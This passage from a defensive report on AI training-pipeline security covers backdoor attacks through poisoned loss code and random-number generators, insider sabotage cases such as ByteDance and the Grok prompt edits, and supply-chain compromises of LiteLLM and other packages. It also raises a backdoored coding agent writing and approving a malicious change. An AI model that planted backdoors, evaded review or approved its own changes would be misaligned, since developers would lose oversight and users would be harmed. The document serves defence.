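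Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several kinds of model. The accuracy figures give the result without the attack, then with it.

| Main task | Trigger and effect | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: any image becomes "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, existing model trained further | One pixel: "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
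| The same | A toy in the scene: "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns: add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% (add) and 1% (multiply) → 95% |
| Count faces in a photo | One pixel: identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood": always positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

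The largest fall in ordinary accuracy was 0.4 percentage points, which few developers would investigate. The film review backdoor is perhaps the most worrying, because anybody who mentions the name sets it off, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. Balancing the losses automatically helped, but by less than the 3% or more that the paper claims. On the two-digit task, it gave 96.0% ordinary accuracy, against 94.5% with equal fixed coefficients.

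The attack lowers throughput and increases memory use because it has to compute extra losses. An attacker can reduce this overhead by interfering with only a tenth of the batches, or by waiting until training is nearly finished. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the remaining overhead reveals the attack only if the developer already knows how long the run should take. The 5% slowdown is hard to detect for the same reason.

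The proposed defence relies on the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. The backdoor loss needs additional operations, so it changes the graph. An expert builds and checks a correct graph, then signs it, and the training software compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step. Occasional checks aren't enough, because the attack can succeed by running on only some steps.

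The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and can't alter the signed graph. That assumption may not hold, because a malicious dependency usually runs inside the same program as the rest of the training code and might be able to change the optimizer or the checker itself. An expert would also have to approve a new graph whenever engineers changed the model's design, which happens often during research.

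These older experiments used a language model with 82 million weights and small image classifiers, so the results don't establish that a blind attacker could give a current language model a complicated secret behaviour. The weakness in the code may still exist, however. In 2020, the tests that came with three popular training libraries checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not that its value was correct. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* made much the same criticism in 2024.

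That paper also extended code poisoning to data theft. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its weights, to keep the data private. The paper shows that a malicious server can still reconstruct the data by altering the training code.

### Attacks on random numbers

More recent work looks at the code that generates random numbers, which reviewers have even less reason to suspect. Training uses these numbers to choose the order of the examples, set the starting weights and temporarily switch off parts of the model, a technique called dropout that helps the model generalise. A formula produces the numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows both the formula and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

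*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) collects earlier attacks that exploit the randomness used in training. By changing the order of the examples, an attacker can slow training, undo progress, lower accuracy or plant a backdoor, although every example is genuine. Bad starting weights can make a model learn slowly or end up less accurate, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. Tampering with dropout can make a model perform badly on chosen categories. In each case the training data would pass a hash check, and the developer would see a run that looked unlucky or badly tuned.

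Prabhu and colleagues also surveyed how widely used libraries produce random numbers. Keras used a fixed piece of text as its default seed. On 32-bit Windows, PyTorch relied on the computer's clock, whose value an attacker may be able to guess. Most libraries tested whether the same seed gave the same numbers, but few tested whether the numbers had the right statistical distribution. As far as the researchers could tell, none put its generator through a full set of standard tests.

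The tool RNGGuard finds the functions in a library that use random numbers and replaces unsafe ones while the program runs. Checking the functions in advance slows the program moderately, and testing the numbers continuously slows it a great deal. Statistical tests also cannot detect an attacker who leaves a sound generator alone and chooses only the seed, because the numbers will still be properly distributed. A developer can guard against some of this by having a separate, trusted program choose the seed, then recomputing the order of the training examples on another machine and comparing it with the order the run used.

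*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacked the random numbers that an image generator uses after training. The generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, so whoever controls the noise has a lot of control over the picture. With a tampered random number function, three versions of Stable Diffusion produced exactly the image the attacker had chosen in all 100 trials of each setting. The attacker had to guess the user's prompt in advance, and without it the pictures were only biased towards the attacker's choice.

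You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable because it leaves the weights, the prompt and the model's own calculations untouched. That seems too strong. In their demonstration, three runs with the same prompt produced identical pictures, which a user who ran the prompt twice might well notice. If the attacker had tampered with an installed library, that library's files would also fail a hash check.

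## Learn from the recorded cases of insider sabotage

An employee could spoil a training run in many ways, but there is little public evidence that any have tried. The best-known case, at ByteDance, rests on accusations that no court is publicly known to have upheld. xAI has acknowledged two unapproved changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, but nobody has publicly established that either was meant to do harm. Developers have to look at sabotage of ordinary software to find facts that a court has tested.

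### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accused an intern on its commercial technology team of tampering with code to disrupt his colleagues' training jobs. The accusation and the replies to it became public over several months in 2024.

| Date in 2024 | Event or claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | The intern changes code to disrupt a research project's training | Company allegation, which he denies |
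| August | ByteDance dismisses him | Company statement |
| Mid-October | Social media posts describe an attack on 8,000 accelerators and losses of $10 million or more | Anonymous allegation |
| 19 October | ByteDance confirms the dismissal but calls these figures seriously exaggerated | Company statement |
| 5 November | An internal notice blames his anger over the sharing of resources | Company allegation, known from press reports |
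| 25 November | A Beijing court accepts ByteDance's suit for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology | Court step, known from press reports |
| 11 December | The AI conference NeurIPS announces a best paper award for research he led | Conference statement |

The press reports are less independent of one another than their number suggests. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) relied on China News Service for the details of the suit. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) relied on the news site of China's state prosecutors, and other outlets used Southern Metropolis Daily or Legal Weekly. All of them passed on ByteDance's side of the dispute, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the tampering happened.

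Even the intern's identity comes from the press, because ByteDance's notice gave only the surname Tian. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* identified him as Tian Keyu, as did the business news service Yicai when it reported the award. Jiang's *TikTok owner ByteDance wins outstanding research award at annual ‘Olympics of AI’* still treated the link between the intern and the prizewinner as speculation. Neither ByteDance nor the prizewinner had answered Jiang's questions.

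An unnamed company insider told Yicai that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern, and complained to the police about defamation. This account is second-hand and comes from the side that is suing him. Searches of the Chinese-language web turned up no account in his own words and no record of a judgment or settlement. The parties may have settled privately, or the court may have ruled without publishing its decision.

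The alleged motive is plausible. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, ByteDance said in its notice that Tian was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources. The head of a Chinese AI institution told Yicai that the two sides had also disagreed about technical direction. AI researchers often compete for accelerators, and a colleague's failed run may free some up. But an employer could easily guess at such a motive, so ByteDance's claim about it adds little to the evidence against Tian.

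In October, ByteDance said that the incident hadn't affected its commercial operations or its large language models, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. In November it complained of a significant waste of resources and asked for 8 million yuan. Although these statements seem to conflict, both could be true because the suit concerns a research project inside the commercial technology team, which TechNode distinguishes from the company's official projects. However, Reuters described the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which doesn't fit ByteDance's account.

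Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reported ByteDance's denial of the rumoured losses, but the headline still stated $10 million in damage as fact. The $1.1 million claimed in the lawsuit is probably a better guide. Legal experts told TechNode that it was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At $2 an hour for each accelerator, it would pay for 550,000 hours, or 1,000 accelerators running for about 23 days. That would be a serious loss for one research team but a small one for ByteDance. Even if ByteDance played down the incident in public, it had reason to claim every loss it could prove in court, so a loss of tens of millions looks unlikely.

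ByteDance has not published a technical account. Lv reported a rumour in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the intern had inserted the harmful code using malware connected with Hugging Face. An anonymous open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, makes more detailed allegations. It describes five months of interference, whereas the company reported two. It also describes changes to shared training software inside containers, where version control did not record them. Nobody has publicly verified the rumour or the letter's allegations. Unrecorded changes of this kind are still worth planning for, because code review would not cover them.

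The social media posts also alleged that the intern attended meetings about the failures while pretending to know nothing, and the open letter claims that he used what he heard there to refine the attack. These claims are unverified too, but a developer that suspects sabotage can easily reduce the risk of a saboteur learning from the investigation by having a few people outside the affected team investigate first.

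An industry insider told Lv that ByteDance had lacked permission isolation, which means limiting each person's access so that one team can't alter another's work. The insider may have been guessing, but even Tian's reported defence, that another intern interfered with the code, implies that an intern could disrupt other people's training. The insider also recommended monitoring for unusual use of permissions, but admitted that this takes considerable money and coordination between departments.

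The award has no bearing on whether Tian did what ByteDance alleges. NeurIPS (2024) gave it to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, an image-generation paper with Tian as the first of five authors, and said its committee judged papers on scientific merit without considering authorship. The open letter asked the conference to reconsider but accepted that the paper was technically sound. If the accusation is true, ByteDance's saboteur was a skilled researcher who would have known how to make a fault look accidental.

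### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

Grok's two incidents involved its system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A new prompt requires no retraining and takes effect as soon as the developer's servers start using it, so one edit can change the answers that millions of people receive.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help. He said xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

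On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, but did not name the person or explain how the process had failed.

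xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Publication lets outsiders spot a harmful instruction, but only if the published text is the text that Grok is actually using. The added checks matter more, provided that software enforces them. A review rule does little if the server will accept a prompt that nobody has reviewed.

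No one has publicly established the intent behind these changes. Babuschkin gave an innocent explanation for the first, and xAI gave no motive for the second. Given their political content, they could conceivably have been attempts at subversion. If so, the May attempt was clumsy, because it made Grok bring up South Africa with people who had asked about something else. An instruction that applied only when users asked about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

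The amount of harm is also a poor guide to intent. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorised. Review and monitoring have to catch honest mistakes as well as sabotage, which makes them easier to justify to a team whose members trust each other.

### Cases that courts have decided

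Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. According to the US Department of Justice, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to them. By August 2019 he had planted code that kept creating new threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) without ending them, until the servers crashed or stopped responding. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

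Lu had prepared for his own dismissal too. He wrote a program that would lock everyone out if his account was no longer active in the company's directory of users. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". On 9 September 2019 the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop. The program ran and locked out thousands of users around the world.

Engineers investigating the crashes traced the harmful code to Lu's user account. His search history showed that he had looked up ways to gain higher privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly. In March 2025 a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The Department of Justice put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

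This was crude work for an experienced software developer. The program's name contained his initials, and a colleague who read the code before it ran would surely have asked what it was for. The company had reduced Lu's access a year earlier, but he evidently still had enough to do the damage. Disabling his account, normally a sensible precaution when an employee leaves, triggered the worst of the damage. An AI developer should therefore search for scheduled jobs and scripts that depend on an account before disabling it.

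David Tinley, a contractor who built spreadsheets for the engineering company Siemens in Pennsylvania, was harder to catch. He hid logic bombs in the spreadsheets, which is code that runs on a chosen date or event. The spreadsheets malfunctioned after a certain date, and for about two years Siemens, unaware of the cause, called Tinley in to repair them. In 2016 Siemens needed an urgent change while he was away, so he had to give its staff his password, and they found the code. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received six months in prison and a $7,500 fine.

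Tinley's method would transfer to machine learning better than Lu's. To Siemens, Tinley looked like an expert who kept fixing unreliable software, and a training team might likewise mistake a saboteur for a helpful engineer who keeps fixing an unreliable cluster. Tinley went undetected as long as nobody else could open the code, so a developer should be wary of any part of its training software that only one person can read or repair.

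| Case | Access held | Time to detection | What gave it away | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | An intern's access to the team's training systems | Two months at most, on the company's dates | Not disclosed | Separate permissions for each team |
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee's ability to edit the prompt | Not disclosed | Users read the prompt | A second person's approval |
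| Grok, May 2025 | Enough to get around prompt review | Hours | Strange answers in public | Servers that refuse unreviewed prompts |
| Lu, 2019 | A developer's account and a company server | About five weeks from the crashes to his suspension | Engineers investigated the crashes | Code review before anything runs |
| Tinley, 2014–2016 | Sole control of locked spreadsheets | About two years | He was away and had to share a password | A second maintainer with full access |

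Software-enforced two-person approval would have made most of these acts harder, though in the ByteDance case only if it also covered the installed training software. None of the cases involved an employee working for a foreign state or a patient outsider like the one who earned the XZ Utils project's trust, so they are a poor guide to professionals, though a reasonable one to impulsive or aggrieved insiders.

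### Why so few machine learning cases are public

Outsiders hear of sabotage only if someone at the company notices the damage and recognises it as deliberate, and the news then gets out, so some cases may never be recorded. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that failures such as hung jobs and invalid numbers are common in training runs, which now use up to tens of thousands of processors. An engineer who restarts failed jobs every week has little reason to suspect a colleague when another one fails.

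Companies also have reasons to keep sabotage quiet. Announcing it would embarrass them and worry their customers, and it might show other employees what is possible. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August and informed his university and two industry associations, but it made its public statement in October, after rumours had spread. Without those rumours, the public might never have heard of the case. Outsiders noticed the changes to Grok because it answers people in public, but they would not have seen a similar edit to an unreleased model's training code.

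A rough calculation shows how little the public record says about frequency. The expected number of public cases is the number of incidents multiplied by three probabilities:

public cases = incidents × P(noticed) × P(recognised as deliberate) × P(made public)

Suppose companies notice half of all incidents and recognise half of those as deliberate, and one in five of the recognised cases becomes public. Then 5% of incidents become public, so one public case would suggest about 20 incidents. If the probabilities were a more optimistic 90%, 90% and 80%, one public case would suggest between one and two. Both sets of probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured them. Chance adds further uncertainty, because if public cases occur at random, seeing one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 public cases per period of the same length.

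The true number may be low, because relatively few people can change the code of a large training run, and most of them have well-paid jobs that a conviction would end. AI companies also find it hard to keep secrets, as ByteDance discovered, so they are unlikely to have hushed up dozens of known cases. But leaks would not reveal sabotage that companies haven't recognised, such as the kind Tinley practised, where the victim sees a technical problem and never looks for a culprit.

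A developer can get better evidence from its own records than from the news. If engineers log every failed or disappointing run along with its cause, the number of unexplained runs is an upper limit on how many of the problems they noticed could be sabotage. A team that can explain 95 of its last 100 failures has five left to investigate, while a team that never recorded the causes can't rule out sabotage in any of the 100.

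## Limit who can change code, training runs and weights

Lu and Tinley did their damage with access that their employers had given them, and anyone who stole their passwords could have done the same. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what each account can change and requiring more than one account for the most important changes. A sensible first step is to find out who has access, because the other controls depend on knowing that. Most of these controls slow research down a little, and people in a hurry find ways around them.

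### List everyone and everything that can write

A developer first needs an inventory of the people and programs that can change each asset. The official permission lists aren't enough, because access to one system often gives access to another. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM carried out to test clients' defences. In one, the attacker gets into a company's network with a phishing email, finds an access token for the code repository on a shared drive, and uses it to add a command to a training file. The training machine then fetches the latest code and runs it. This gives the attacker control of the machine, even if the token's owner never had an account on it. Such machines often hold passwords for other parts of the training system.

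In another attack, the stolen credentials gave read-only access to SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, but write access to the storage that held its model files. This allowed the attacker to replace a model with a tampered one. An inventory that covered SageMaker but not the storage would have missed this route. The tampered file ran the attacker's commands when a server loaded it, so the test didn't show that anyone could change the model's answers unnoticed.

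| Asset | Obvious writers | Writers that are easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Engineers | Coding agents, and owners of the repository account |
| Training machines | Researchers | Anyone who can edit a start-up script, or code that the machine fetches automatically |
| Checkpoints and finished models | The training job | Anyone who can write to the underlying storage |
| Released software | The build pipeline | Anyone who can edit the pipeline's instructions |
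| Logs | The systems that produce them | Administrators who can delete records |

Making the inventory takes engineers some time but barely slows research. Keeping it current is harder, because researchers continually set up new tools and connect them to old ones. A program can collect the permissions from every known system each day, but it won't find an experimental server that nobody has registered.

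### Give out less access, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions that their work requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people can each change the training code alone, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of being hostile or of having their account compromised. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

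If only 50 people can change the code, the chance falls to about 5%. Many of the other 450 probably only need to read the code or change a copy of it.

The same principle applies to programs. LiteLLM's *security best practices*, a guide for users of the AI software package, recommends giving each production workload its own key, so that an administrator can revoke one key without interrupting other workloads. This helps in an emergency, because people hesitate to revoke a key when they don't know what will stop working.

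Least privilege makes researchers wait for access. Someone who needs to repair a colleague's failed job at night may have to wake an administrator first. To avoid such delays, managers tend to grant more access than people need, colleagues borrow each other's accounts, and people rarely ask to give up permissions they no longer use. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would solve part of the problem.

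Credentials should also expire quickly, for example within an hour, so that a stolen key stops working even if nobody remembers to replace it. After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* announced a plan to replace long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. According to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that some of the keys stolen in that attack still worked almost five months later, although affected organisations had said that they had replaced them all.

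A training run can last for weeks, so software that uses short-lived credentials has to keep renewing them, and a failed renewal could stop the run. Engineers are then tempted to give the run a permanent key, which they may forget to revoke. Short-lived credentials also do little against an attacker who controls the machine that requests them, since the attacker can use it to request more.

### Separate research from production

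Researchers need somewhere to try unreviewed code, install unfamiliar packages and break things. A developer can give them a research environment for this and keep a separate production environment for the main training runs and the models it plans to release. Code should enter production only after review. A compromised research machine can then ruin experiments, but it can't directly change the main training runs.

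Separating research from production costs more than the earlier controls because the developer has to maintain two sets of machines. Some faults also appear only at full scale, so researchers sometimes have to investigate them in production. Researchers may also want to test an idea on the latest checkpoint. Letting them copy it into the research environment protects the original from changes, but each copy gives a thief another target.

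Attackers often use passwords to cross the boundary between the research and production environments. In one of Hawkins's attacks, a data scientist's notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) contained the plain-text password for the server that tracked the company's models, so anyone who could open the notebook could log in to the server. Shared storage and shared container images can also connect the two environments. The environments are separate only if research accounts don't work in production, which a developer can test directly.

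### Require a second person's approval

If every change needs two people, one hostile or compromised person is no longer enough. With the same 500 people, the chance that there are at least two in a given year is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ − 500 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 9%

The second subtraction removes the cases with exactly one such person. Even 9% overestimates the chance of successful sabotage, because the two people would have to find each other and be able to approve each other's changes. If the 500 people work in teams of five and only teammates can approve a change, the chance that any team contains two such people falls to about 0.1%.

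These figures assume that one person being hostile or compromised doesn't change the chance that anyone else is, and that an honest reviewer always catches a malicious change. Neither assumption is safe. The table shows how the result changes under other invented assumptions.

| What the attacker needs | Yearly chance that someone has it |
|---|---|
| One person's access, with no review | 39% |
| Two hostile or compromised people anywhere in the company | 9% |
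| Two in the same team of five | 0.1% |
| One person, if one attacker in ten can recruit a colleague | 5% |
| One person, if reviewers miss three malicious changes in ten | 14% |
| The same, if the attacker can try three times | 28% |
| One server that holds two engineers' tokens, with a 2% yearly chance of a break-in | 2% |

In this example, careless review raises the risk most. Several attempts double the attacker's chances, so a reviewer who finds something suspicious should report it as well as reject it. Otherwise the author can call it a mistake and try again with a better disguise. Breaking into the server gives an attacker two people's access at once, which makes it 20 times as likely a route as two malicious teammates, however carefully everyone reviews.

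Requiring a second person to approve each change delays work whenever the author has to wait for a reviewer. Developers can reduce the delay by requiring approval only for production code, run settings and the pipeline, and not for experiments. People most often get around the rule by approving changes without reading them, particularly when a trusted colleague says a change is urgent. Administrators can usually switch the rule off, and an executive can tell the author and the reviewer to let a change through. The rule also has to cover every route into production. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but somebody still changed the prompt without approval.

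AI laboratories have published some information about their approval rules, mostly for model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls, along with stricter procedures for managing changes. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service that sends requests for sensitive resources, including weights, to designated approvers and can grant access for a limited time. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often staff get exceptions. Requiring approval to read weights also protects mainly against theft rather than sabotage.

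### Protect the logs and close old accounts

Logs help investigators work out what a saboteur changed, though they don't prevent sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging, access controls and insider threat programmes among the main parts of infrastructure security. A simple way to protect logs is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system where nobody can edit or delete it. Different people should administer the two systems. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that a missing or altered entry breaks the chain of hashes.

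Keeping permanent logs hardly slows researchers, but it can expose passwords, which logs sometimes contain. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault that could write its users' credentials into logs in readable form. A permanent log would have kept those credentials, so the software has to remove secrets before it sends entries to the log. A careful saboteur can still avoid detection by using a colleague's account, working on a system that keeps no logs, or relying on nobody reading them.

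When an employee leaves or changes teams, the developer should remove their access the same day. This disrupts research little unless jobs depend on the person's account. Those jobs would stop, so colleagues have a reason to leave the account open. Long-running jobs should therefore have their own accounts. This also makes a trap like Lu's easier to notice, since no legitimate program would need to check whether one employee still had an account. Disabling the main account may not be enough, because the person may have copied tokens or know shared passwords that still work. The inventory should list these as well, so that someone can replace them.

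### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

In October 2026 an attacker got past most of these controls at LiteLLM. The package lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs on systems that hold valuable keys. The security company Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

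LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack, but the attacker came in through a different system. According to IT-Administrator's German report *LiteLLM*, the project had moved releases to a private repository, begun signing its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports, based on the company's own analysis, that somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of its Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

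On 10 October, more than four months later, the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token, which its agents needed only to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation instead of a separate service account, and that nobody had narrowed its permissions. The token could therefore control every repository.

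That evening, the attacker used the owner's token to run automated jobs that sent out the tokens of two engineers who could help make releases. The attacker deleted the records of those jobs within minutes and then waited 11 days.

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release and the account on the office device had to approve it. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October, the attacker switched off the protection on the main code and pointed the release pipeline at "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The company's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM later acknowledged.

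The package reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. About 15 minutes later, the attacker deleted the release records, which left investigators with fewer logs. An outside researcher, Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The malicious container images remained available until 14:20.

The payload collected cloud credentials, passwords and the login files of AI coding tools. It ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours later to see which AI models they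 could reach. A credential with a one-hour life would have expired by then, although a faster attacker could have used it in time. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken the tokens from its logs, and early reports repeated this, but the analysis it published on 23 October replaced that account. The owner's token gave the attacker the engineers' tokens and the power to switch off the code protection, so the two approvals depended on one stolen token even though they came from two accounts. The company therefore overstated its defenses when it said on the first day that the attacker had to defeat multiple independent security controls.

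Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. A token that could only propose changes would have limited the attacker to proposals that somebody might have rejected. The office device might not have stopped the release, since someone with the owner's powers might have been able to change the approval rule too, but it would at least have forced the attacker to take another step that somebody could notice.

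### When AI agents write most of the code

LiteLLM gave its agents too much access while using them for routine coding work, and other developers now rely on agents much more heavily. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though this self-reported figure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed that code. Banerjee and Aarne mention an earlier report by the creator of Anthropic's coding tool that AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025.

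Agents make the two-person rule ambiguous. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, two accounts have taken part but only one person. The rule should count the engineer as an author and require approval from someone else. A second agent can help find mistakes, but it isn't an independent reviewer if it runs on the same model, since both may miss the same mistakes. If that model were backdoored, it could write and approve a malicious change.

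The amount of code is a more immediate problem. Suppose a team of 20 engineers produces 40 changes a day and each change takes 20 minutes to review, so each engineer spends 40 minutes a day reviewing. If agents raise the output to 200 changes, reviewing them as carefully would take each engineer three hours and 20 minutes a day. A team that adopted agents to work faster is unlikely to accept that delay, so its reviewers will probably start skimming.

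There is little public evidence on review load, but LiteLLM's records suggest that a busy project can receive more than 100 bug reports and proposed changes a day. GitHub numbers both in a single sequence for each project. LiteLLM's incident reports mention change 26225, which the team merged on 29 April 2026, and change 40455, which it used for a fix on 9 September, so the project received about 14,200 new items in 19 weeks. Many were probably duplicates or proposals that nobody accepted, and the numbers don't show how many came from AI.

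Even a small change can be hard to review. In August, a LiteLLM engineer changed one line so that records of failed requests passed through an existing function that hides passwords. The records contained a reference to themselves, which the function couldn't handle, and they roughly doubled in size with every retry. One customer had a single process grow to 61 gigabytes of memory. This was an honest mistake that must have looked like a sensible precaution, and a malicious line could look just as sensible.

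A developer can't review every line equally closely, so human reviewers should concentrate on the code where a bad change would do the most harm: the loss calculation, data filters, build pipeline and permission settings. Automated tests can cover more of the rest. This leaves some risk, because an attacker who knows which files get less attention will try those first, and code in an unprotected file may still run on a machine that can reach protected ones.

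Giving each agent its own account would limit the damage when review fails. The account should be able to propose changes to the repositories the agent works on, but not approve them, edit the pipeline or read other people's credentials. It should expire when the task ends. Logs should record which agent made each change and who asked for it, so that investigators don't mistake an agent's work for an engineer's. If the agent's key leaks, an administrator can revoke it without locking out a person, so there is less reason to leave it active.

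Setting this up takes work, and an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes stop and wait for a person. Engineers can most easily get around the restriction by running the agent on a laptop under their own login, which gives it all of their access. Such laptops are attractive targets, and the October payload searched for the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. A written policy won't prevent this, but the repository can refuse changes from agents that don't use their own accounts when it can tell that an agent made them.

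## Control third-party packages and build tools

A developer can require two approvals for every line its staff write and still run thousands of outside packages that no one on staff has read. A package normally runs with the permissions of whoever installs it. On an engineer's laptop, it can usually read the engineer's access tokens, and on a build server it may be able to reach the keys used to sign and publish software. In 2026 attackers used infected packages to get into several companies' systems, including OpenAI's.

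### How an installed package comes to run

A project keeps a list of the packages it needs. An installer, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, looks up each name in a registry, picks a version that fits the request, and does the same for that package's dependencies. If the list gives only a name, the installer normally takes the newest version. Build servers often repeat this process for every job, so they can install a malicious release minutes after it is published, without anyone deciding to update.

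Once the files are on the machine, a payload can start in several ways.

| When the payload starts | What starts it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| During installation | A script that the package asks the installer to run | Axios, TanStack |
| Whenever Python starts | A file ending in .pth, which Python reads at start-up | LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| When a program loads the infected file | Ordinary code inside the package | LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
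| When a build pipeline uses a tool | The tool itself | Trivy |

Developers can install an infected package without choosing it. The LiteLLM project warned in March that its infected versions could also have arrived through other software that depends on it, such as frameworks for building AI agents.

### How attackers get into a package

The simplest attacks exploit names. Typosquatting relies on an engineer mistyping a package's name, but an installer can also fetch the wrong package when the name is correct. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, kept a dependency called torchtriton on its own package server. In December 2022, an attacker published a different package under the same name on PyPI. People who used pip to install PyTorch's daily test version on Linux got the attacker's package, because pip gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's server. The package collected SSH keys,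 which engineers use to log in to other machines, and other files from their home folders. It was available for about five days. PyTorch's team then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can do more damage by releasing a new version of a package that people already use. PyPI's April 2026 incident report on LiteLLM describes how the payload in such a release can steal more publishing credentials from the machines that install it, which the attacker then uses to infect more packages. An attacker can also collect such credentials by infecting a tool that runs inside other projects' build pipelines.

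The slowest way to compromise a package is to become one of its maintainers. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression package found in most Linux systems. Other accounts, which were probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to make releases and, without stealing a password or breaking the project's rules for releases, published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor on 24 February 2024. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March.

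### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that searches software for known security flaws. Attackers still had working credentials from an earlier break-in at Trivy. According to Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub plug-in. A tag is a label that points to a version of the code, and anyone with sufficient permission can move it. A project that had used the same tag for months could therefore suddenly receive malicious code. Aqua contained the attack after about three hours.

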